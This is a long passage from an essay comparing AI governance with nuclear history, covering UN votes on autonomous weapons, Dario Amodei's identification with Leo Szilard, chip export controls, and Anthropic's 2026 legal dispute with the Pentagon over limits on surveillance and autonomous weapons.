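In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president called for new law on autonomous weapons, and Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. That December the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, by 152 votes to 4. A year later it passed a second by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The second resolution created a forum open to every UN member, which met in New York in 2025.

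The vote in December 2025 was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States among the opponents, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. The United States had not voted against the earlier resolutions. On the same day, the Assembly addressed Nolan's greatest worry by demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against that resolution, including the United States, Britain and France, even though those three had already promised to keep people in charge.

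These majorities committed states to little, because Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding and these mostly called for more discussion. Support hardly grew after 2024, and 163 countries backed the 2026 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Campaigners counted only 98 countries that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

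In September 2026 the CCW's members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards treaty talks. Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of weakening the text. The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their five-yearly review conference. Austria and six other states proposed to open negotiations on a binding agreement, and the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, suggested finishing a protocol within two years.

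The United States wanted five years of talks towards non-binding guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate a text first and decide its legal force later. This was a retreat for Germany, which had supported a treaty at Vienna.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night, when delegates argued over single words. By about two in the morning, supporters had given up the promise of a binding protocol, and the draft called for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase Guterres had used in his message to the conference. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half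 past three the draft contained neither. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is largely true, since either can still block a binding text, but the United States also accepted a shorter timetable than it had asked for and an outcome that could still be a treaty. Thöni said the deal showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) quotes a diplomat from the pro-treaty side who thought it "could have been much worse". The deal is still a failure when measured against Schallenberg's closing window, because two and a half years after Vienna, governments had not even agreed to start negotiating the treaty that Guterres had wanted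 finished by then.

Vetoes helped to defeat both the Baruch Plan for atomic energy and the plan for autonomous weapons discussed in Geneva. Baruch wanted to stop countries from vetoing the punishment of violators, but the Soviet Union would not agree. In the Geneva talks, every member had a veto.

Supporters can still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the opponents. Austria has done this with nuclear weapons. Kmentt organised a conference in Vienna in 2014 on their effects on people, and it led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons three years later. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

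The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines is a more hopeful example. Canada and its allies also negotiated it outside the CCW, whose members had failed to agree on a ban. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the countries that joined have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn because they want mines to defend their borders.

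## Dario Amodei's choice of Leo Szilard over Oppenheimer

In June 2026 the journalist Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. Amodei replied, in Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, that he "most identified with" Leo Szilard, the physicist who first had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He called Oppenheimer "a failure case", an example of what should not happen. He did not think the world would get through the arrival of AI with "larger-than-life personalities" who try to be at the centre of everything. He said that many powerful actors have an interest in AI, and that it will end well only with checks and balances everywhere.

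Amodei was thinking of Oppenheimer's prominence, rather than the conscience most people have in mind when they invoke him. He did not explain what had failed. The problem may have been that Oppenheimer came to stand for a whole side of the argument over the hydrogen bomb, so his opponents could weaken that side by discrediting him. This is more plausible than the idea that he had too much power, since he worked under Groves, and it would support Amodei's point about not relying on individuals.

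### The book and its readers

Chang's question began with Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning history of nearly 900 pages, published in 1986. Amodei counts it among his favourite books. It opens with Szilard, who foresaw the bomb, waiting to cross a London street in 1933. Oppenheimer becomes important only much later.

The book has had a following among AI researchers since at least 2023. When Kevin Roose visited Anthropic for the New York Times that summer, some employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer, a comparison Amodei later rejected. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the book became especially popular after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted a national AI project.

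Readers have taken different lessons from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, an AI governance researcher was most struck by the last chapters, in which scientists and policymakers start to grasp what the weapon means for world politics. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, concluded more bleakly that "any war-making device that can be built will be built". *Notes on Dark Sun* instead recommends Rhodes's sequel about the hydrogen bomb, because by then American physicists already had their new technology and were scaling it up in a race with a communist rival, while secrets leaked and a shortage of computing power held them back.

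Rhodes is less alarmed than many of these readers. Cory Weinberg of The Information visited him in Seattle in August 2026, when Rhodes was 89. Rhodes has never met Amodei, but in late 2025 he travelled to San Francisco to address Anthropic's employee book club, which had ordered 100 copies. He told Weinberg that the first thing that struck him about AI was the "moral panic", the feeling that a new technology will destroy the world, which he thinks comes up every time. When the English began to burn coal in the 17th century, preachers called it the devil's excrement, and people protested against cars too. People then slowly surround a technology with social, legal and moral controls, he said, "until we turn it into a human artifact". He is now writing a comic novel in which robots take over the world and turn out to be stupider than the children left on it.

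Rhodes had sounded more worried in 2023, when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was little question that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and that people had no idea what was coming. The two views are compatible, because a technology can transform the world and still come under control. In the same interview he argued that the bomb had done some good by making war between great powers too dangerous to fight. By his figures, war and the Holocaust killed 15 million people in 1943, and deaths from war have stayed at one or two million a year since 1945.

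His examples are less reassuring than he suggests. Although the preachers were wrong about the devil, they were right that coal was harmful, and Britain passed its first Clean Air Act only in 1956, after a smog had killed thousands of Londoners. Controlling a technology slowly works if the damage in the meantime is bearable. Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at up to 25%, and he doubts that the damage from AI will be bearable.

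### What Szilard did before the war

Szilard was a Hungarian Jew who had made his career in Berlin, where he and Einstein patented a refrigerator. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about a war fought with atomic bombs. He fled to London the next year, after Hitler took power, and thought of the chain reaction that September. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those two could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. In a bomb, 80 doublings take less than a millionth of a second and produce about a million billion billion neutrons, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

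Szilard did not yet know that uranium was the right element, or that its atoms could split. He patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep it secret, and they had agreed by 1936. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy who calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent contained the beginnings of a good idea along with many bad ones. It relied on some particles that turned out to be unstable and on some reactions that would have released no energy. Szilard wanted to bombard a range of elements with neutrons and see what happened, starting with iridium, which is 15 places before uranium in the periodic table.

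Wellerstein thinks Szilard meant his secret patent to force British military officials to examine the idea and perhaps pay for research, which they did not do. He thinks Szilard never expected the patent to stop the Germans. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that the search had not begun so early, because it might have given Germany the bomb before Britain or America.

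The discovery of fission gave Szilard the reaction he had been missing. In New York in early 1939, he borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium and used it to show that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. He also asked physicists in several countries not to publish such results. American, British and Danish physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and the ban failed because it needed every leading laboratory to join. Joliot-Curie's team reported that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average (the accepted figure is now about 2.5) and that a chain reaction looked possible.

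That summer Szilard persuaded Einstein to sign the letter to Roosevelt. He was now asking the US government to take the bomb seriously while trying to keep the knowledge behind it from Germany.

### How far the warnings worked

Katja Grace wrote her 72-page study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Admirers had held Szilard up as proof that someone can foresee a dangerous technology years ahead and make it safer, and MIRI wanted to know whether this was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilard's predictions were very good. He foresaw the chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any then in use, and its possible role in a war with Germany.

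His actions had more mixed results. Grace could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. His campaign for secrecy was more successful, as he kept many sensitive results out of the journals and encouraged others to do the same. However, Joliot-Curie's paper largely ended his first attempt and prompted several countries to start weapons research. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German programme, but that this may have made little difference because it was far behind for other reasons.

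The effect of the letter to Roosevelt is more disputed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* credits him with a pivotal role in launching the Manhattan Project, and Physics World says the letter eventually led to it. Grace found that the letter led to a government committee on uranium, but not to the later acceleration. Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the date of the first bomb would have changed much without the letter. The committee paid for modest experiments, and by 1941 the American view was that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. British scientists sent a report that concluded otherwise, but the committee's chairman did not pass it on. A British visitor had to persuade Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, in person. Bush then took over the research and sped it up.

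Wellerstein's account fits the dates better, since three years passed between the letter and the Manhattan Project. He admits that his judgement is speculative and that the committee may have kept some physicists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. Szilard's most direct contribution to the bomb was probably helping Fermi build the first reactor.

Wellerstein thinks the secrecy campaign mattered most in the long run, though not in a way Szilard planned. Individual scientists first censored themselves, then physics journals began withholding papers, then civilian officials took over the screening, and by 1943 the army was in charge. Nearly everyone involved expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

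### Amodei as Szilard

Amodei has some basis for comparing himself to Szilard, who had the idea first. At OpenAI he worked on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power even if the method stays the same. He recalls that few people believed this at the time. He had measurements to support it, which Szilard lacked in 1934. But several other people in AI could also be compared to Szilard. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Rhodes on his podcast in 2023, he named Ilya Sutskever, one of the students who built the 2012 network with Hinton, as the Szilard of AI.

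The resemblance is weakest on the point Amodei cared about most, that nobody should be at the centre, because few people are closer to the centre of AI than he is. Szilard led no company, sold no product and held no office. He had to persuade people, and often failed. Amodei runs one of the most valuable private companies in the world and decides who may use its models. Fortune reported in October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, that its seven founders together held shares worth about $200 billion. They have pledged to give most of their wealth away.

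Amodei could reply that Szilard's life shows why he needs the company. Officials ignored Szilard's patent, and in 1945 he petitioned in vain against using the bomb on Japan. One might well conclude from this that scientists have to own some of a dangerous technology to influence it. Amodei told Chang that it is very hard to hold back a powerful model "if you're not the leading player". In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the longer version of the interview, he said that the trustworthy companies should act together and leave the rest little choice but to adopt the same standards. This strategy is reasonable, but the case for it is also a case against following Szilard's example.

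He has also asked for outside limits on his own power. He told Chang that the private development of AI was "a dangerous and unstable situation", that he was scared of either companies or governments having the technology, and that the law should require testing before release. The New Republic reported that in a policy plan that June he proposed letting the government block models it considers too risky. These proposals make his talk of checks and balances more credible, although they change nothing for the company until a government acts on them.

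Amodei most resembles Szilard in his view of a dangerous technology, though he did not mention this to Chang. In 1939 Szilard believed that the bomb was dangerous, that his own side should build it first and that the enemy should not learn how. Amodei believes roughly the same about AI. He warns of its dangers while building it, and he worries constantly about theft. The Information reports that at OpenAI he wrote some early memos on computers with no internet connection, and that he feared being kidnapped in China. He also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips. Both men later urged restraint, Szilard with his petition and Amodei with a call in September 2026 to slow down.

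Szilard is an awkward model because the German bomb he feared did not exist. *Are you really in a race?* pairs him with Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst who believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had in fact decided against a large missile build-up in 1958. The essay argues that in both cases well-meaning people mainly sped up a dangerous development on their own side. Szilard had far less evidence about Germany than Amodei has about China, but his example is still a reason to keep checking whether the race is real.

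### Chips for China and bombs for North Korea

In Chang's film, Amodei says that selling AI chips to China is a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He had made the same comparison in Davos in January 2026, shortly after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, sell China one of its more powerful chips. He objects to such sales because he believes a Chinese lead in AI would be bad for America and for democracy in the world.

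Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been arguing with Amodei about export controls on chips for more than a year. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei's support for the controls drew a public rebuke from Huang. Huang mainly argues that the controls backfire, because Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will learn to make their own. He also argues that America gains if developers everywhere depend on its technology. In Paris in June 2025, he said that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an "outrageous lie" in a podcast interview the next month. Fortune (2025) described their dispute as a war of words.

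The comparison between chips and nuclear weapons is exaggerated. A nuclear weapon is a finished product with one purpose, while a chip is a component that can also run a hospital's software. China already has nuclear weapons and advanced AI, so chips would add to its strength without giving it an entirely new power. A closer precedent is Britain's sale of Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The Soviets copied the engines, and the copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought American pilots over Korea. The sale supports Amodei's policy without a comparison to nuclear weapons, because it was an ordinary commercial deal that helped a rival and that Britain could not undo.

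Atomic history also partly supports Huang. In 1944 the United States and Britain began to buy up the world's known uranium, and Groves thought a shortage of good ore would help hold the Soviet Union back for as long as 20 years. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, partly because its troops seized uranium in Germany and prospectors found more in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so controls on them may work for longer. The resulting lead would still be temporary, and the United States would need a plan for using it.

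Both executives have money at stake, since Huang wants to sell chips and Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors cannot get them. But Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, so Amodei takes some risk by attacking its business in public.

### "Doom marketing"

Chang also asked Amodei about the charge that his warnings are "doom marketing". A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and Huang said that people who talk of AI wiping out jobs are scaring the public. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, in The New Republic, argues that the measures the companies propose are sensible but too modest for people who think civilisation may be a year or two from serious danger. It does not accuse them of simple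 hypocrisy, because if one company stopped, its staff would leave for competitors, its investors would sue, and China would continue.

Amodei replied to Chang that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing". He blamed social media for cutting his interviews to three seconds of doom and leaving out the remedies he always discusses. He pointed to his long January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which has about five pages on the difference between automating tasks and eliminating jobs. This is a fair defence of his sincerity, but a detailed warning can still advertise a product.

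Amodei's better reply is that caution has cost Anthropic sales. In the spring of 2026 the company decided not to release Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws in other companies' software, including 271 in Firefox. It gave access only to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. Amodei said this "hurt us enormously commercially". He also said Anthropic had earlier cut off access to its models in China, which cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue.

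The decision not to sell Mythos is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic probably lost sales but also benefited. Early users called the model a superweapon, and the refusal to sell it put Anthropic in the news almost every week. Amodei himself pointed out that Mythos had greatly sped up research inside Anthropic and would have done the same elsewhere, so withholding it also kept a useful tool from his competitors. He added that the company could be more cautious now that it was ahead. Its decision to give up revenue from Chinese customers is better evidence, because the company was smaller then and the decision attracted much less attention.

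The fears are older than Anthropic, which counts against the idea that they began as publicity. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, has argued in papers since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also doubts that money explains the companies' behaviour. He suspects that Amodei and Altman believe in a kind of salvation through technology, and thinks they could stop building the most alarming AI agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. The claim about revenue is hard to accept, since Bloomberg credits much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which carry out long tasks on their own.

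Amodei probably means what he says and profits from saying it. Fortune reported that the risks listed in Anthropic's share offering include the end of humanity. Such a warning is unlikely to attract investors, but listing possible risks also protects a company from lawsuits. Szilard had a similar but milder conflict of interest. In the mid-1930s he was asking for research money while describing a new source of enormous energy, and Wellerstein thinks the people who took him for a crank may have had a point. But they could not have judged from his need for funds whether a chain reaction was possible, because that required an experiment.

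## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and who decides how a technology is used

By the time Amodei distanced himself from Oppenheimer in June 2026, commentators had been comparing the two men for months. The Atlantic ran an article headlined "Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment". Amodei had refused to let the US military use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for two purposes, and the government had responded by trying to bar his company from all federal business.

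### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

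In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He thought today's models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, though fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to surveillance because it threatened people's rights. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out much surveillance.

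The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was therefore more about who could forbid these uses than about what the military would do. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

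Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The act, passed in 1950, lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused, and pointed out that Hegseth was calling Claude a danger in the first threat and essential in the second. On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

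Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran.

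In August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the government did not have to show a bad motive, because the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

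In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Under the current rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems but may not make its contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

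### Oppenheimer and Truman, October 1945

Erik Torenberg, a partner at the investment firm a16z, began his essay on the dispute with the scene in Nolan's film where Oppenheimer visits President Truman. The real meeting took place in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945, ten weeks after Japan announced its surrender. Nobody made a transcript, so the details come from what the two men later told others.

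According to Bird and Sherwin's *American Prometheus*, Truman wanted Oppenheimer's help with a bill on atomic energy. Truman said they should define the national problem first and then the international one. After a long silence, Oppenheimer suggested that it might be best to begin with the international problem. Truman asked when the Russians would have a bomb. Oppenheimer did not know, and Truman said he knew they never would. At some point Oppenheimer said he felt he had blood on his hands.

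Truman's contempt for that remark is well documented. In May 1946 Oppenheimer wrote to him questioning the planned atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. Truman passed the letter to Dean Acheson with a note calling him a "cry baby scientist" who had spent most of their earlier meeting wringing his hands. Truman's reply during that meeting is less certain because his accounts differ. In one, he said the blood was on his own hands and Oppenheimer should let him worry about it. In another, he offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief.

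Nolan used the handkerchief and had Truman insult Oppenheimer where Oppenheimer could hear it. He also had Truman say that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. That line is not in the historical accounts, but it is close in meaning to Truman's claim that the blood was on his own hands.

The scene has come to represent the idea that the maker feels guilty and the state decides. But Truman and Oppenheimer also disagreed about what the state should decide, and Oppenheimer's remark about blood has overshadowed his argument for international control. The rule that the president decides whether to use atomic bombs was also new. The order of 25 July 1945 had let commanders drop more atomic bombs as soon as the bombs were ready. Truman stopped this on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, and required his approval for any further use.

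### A company that owns the bomb

Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, noticed that everyone in the film takes government control of the bomb for granted, and imagined a world in which a private company controlled it instead. In mid-1945 the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed company that sells fast food and weapons, tests an atomic bomb at its headquarters in Los Alamos. Truman is facing an invasion of Japan that could cost a huge number of lives, and he wants to buy the two bombs in stock. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, replies that the board is not comfortable with using them on cities. McBombalds will stage a demonstration for Japanese observers at an uninhabited site. It will also sell Truman a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near a population centre, but will keep its own arsenal free of that restriction.

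Torenberg admits that the right answer for Truman is not obvious. He does not claim that the US government will always use AI responsibly, but he thinks anyone who objects to military control must explain why somebody else deserves the power. His firm, a16z, has a financial interest in the answer because it has invested in OpenAI, which replaced some of what the Pentagon lost, and in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Both companies benefit if the Pentagon prefers suppliers that accept its terms.

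The real Oppenheimer did not have the scruples that Torenberg gives him. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and several colleagues in Chicago, including Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Oppenheimer sat on the panel that considered the question and reported that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. The head of McBombalds is more like Szilard, except that he owns the bomb, so he matches Amodei, who identifies with Szilard, better than Torenberg may have realised.

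Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has long criticised American surveillance and the war on terror, thought Amodei had objected too late. In *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, published in Forever Wars, he compared Anthropic to someone who sells the comic-book villain Doctor Doom a lathe for making robot parts and is then surprised by the robots. He noted that Amodei never offered to walk away from the contract, and wrote that Amodei "set Anthropic up to be fired" instead of resigning on principle.

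The charge of lateness is partly unfair, since the two limits were in Anthropic's military terms from the start and the Pentagon asked to remove them. Ackerman's criticism of how much Amodei accepted is stronger. Amodei's surveillance limit protects only Americans, and the military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The article's title is also too generous to Oppenheimer, who helped choose a target and stayed at Los Alamos until after the bombs were dropped. Rotblat, who left, fits Ackerman's idea of a principled scientist much better.

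Galloway, a business professor who also sells commentary, imagined Oppenheimer raising venture capital but did not discuss the Pentagon. He complained that a few companies take AI's profits and leave the public with its risks, and he found it "obnoxious and unhelpful" for founders to raise the alarm after becoming billionaires. Like Torenberg, he is uncomfortable with private ownership, but he wants the government to regulate the companies, while Torenberg wants it to have access to what they make. A government could do both, or it could use AI freely while regulating its makers very little.

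### Whether a model is like a finished bomb

Claude did not have the kill switch that makes McBombalds look dangerous. In March a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Nobody disputed the evidence before the California district court that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to a deployed model, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. If McBombalds had sold on the same terms, Truman would have received a working bomb after promising not to use it on cities, and the company could not have enforced that promise.

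The appeals court had a better argument about dependence. Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude behaves when training it, and Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". A buyer of the 1945 bombs would also have depended on specialists, because half of the polonium that helped start the chain reaction decayed in about 138 days, and it had to be replaced. An AI buyer also needs the supplier's next model, because the old one soon falls behind its rivals. But every AI company has this power over its customers. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and it conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

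Claude's unpredictability helped the government in court, but it also supports Amodei's position. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had raised much the same concern about putting Claude in charge of weapons. One of Anthropic's two objections was that its product was not good enough for the job, whereas McBombalds had a moral objection to a bomb that worked. The Pentagon may be willing to take that risk, but a supplier has an ordinary reason not to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

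In Torenberg's story, McBombalds is also the only company with a bomb. When the Pentagon lost Claude, it lost a product that Hegseth praised for its "exquisite capabilities", but it could still buy AI from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, with which it also had contracts. The story would be more relevant if one company moved far ahead of the others. In April 2026, while the lawsuits continued, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's bug-finding model, Mythos.

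Torenberg can fairly hold Amodei to his own comparisons. Amodei has likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, so he can hardly expect officials to treat Anthropic's models as ordinary software. But the comparison doesn't settle which controls officials should adopt, because people who fear a weapon may want the military to have it or may want strict limits on everyone who uses it.

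### Whether a supplier may set terms

Companies often set conditions on government contracts. DuPont, which built the plutonium plants at Hanford for the Manhattan Project, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and insisted on leaving the atomic business after the war, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Those conditions concerned DuPont's own role, and the company never asked for a say in where the army would drop the bomb.

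Elon Musk came closer to Torenberg's Oppenheimer in 2022, when he refused to provide Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Russian-occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian naval drone attack. He was a private owner making a decision about a particular operation during a war. Amodei says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military. A ban agreed in advance interferes less than a refusal during an attack, because commanders can plan around it or buy from someone else.

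Michael had one serious argument that Anthropic wanted more than this. He said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. A commander under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Such calls would have made the limits less rigid, but they would also have required the company to make decisions during emergencies. A ban without exceptions would avoid that, but it would also forbid a use that both sides might consider justified.

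The Pentagon could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which veterans of Trump's first administration founded. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Uncertainty about Claude is a poor reason to tell every defence contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, though it is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. The equivalent in Torenberg's story would be Truman forbidding the army's suppliers to do unrelated business with McBombalds.

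### Elected governments and the law

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth contrasted the American people with "unelected tech executives". They were right that the president has the better claim to decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Amodei himself agrees that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the right to make those decisions does not automatically include a right to any product on any terms. Congress can require companies by law to supply the military in an emergency. No court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act would have let Hegseth remove Anthropic's limits, because he did not use the act.

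The government's claim is weaker for surveillance. Torenberg's story has no counterpart to surveillance, because its bombs would fall only on an enemy. Limits on domestic surveillance protect citizens from their own elected officials. A government that can watch its opponents closely may also become harder to vote out, which weakens the reason for trusting it.

After the war, the elected government put the bomb under civilian control. Truman had wanted Oppenheimer's help with a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. Oppenheimer supported the bill, but many younger scientists were dismayed by it and, though they owned no part of the bomb, lobbied successfully for an alternative. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, made nearly all material for bombs government property and put it under a civilian commission. When the military asked for custody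 of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

Congress could settle much of the present dispute without taking over AI companies. It could require agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data. A bill to do this passed the House in 2024 but never became law. Congress could also decide how much human control autonomous weapons need. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it. The courts have been interpreting supply-chain laws, and a final victory for either side would leave both questions open.

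Government ownership on the model of 1946 would give the state all the power that Torenberg fears a company might have. Amodei thinks AI is too powerful for either companies or governments to control fully, according to The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei*. In November 2025 he told CBS that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025). After the break with the Pentagon he called on Congress to set limits, and his June plan would let the government block unsafe models "in a narrow way", according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026).

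Amodei can consistently want the government to have the power to block a model and still refuse Hegseth's demand, because that power lets officials prevent a use of AI, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to permit every lawful one. His discomfort about a few companies making these decisions is harder to reconcile with Anthropic writing the two limits itself. He can defend the limits as temporary until Congress acts, but Congress may not act, and a company can drop such limits whenever it wants the business. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

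## Resignations, open letters and calls to slow down by AI staff

Amodei could refuse the Pentagon because he runs a company. Most people who build AI are employees, as nearly all the atomic scientists were. An employee who objects can argue internally, collect signatures or leave, and Manhattan Project scientists did all three in the last year of the war.

### Three protests inside the Manhattan Project

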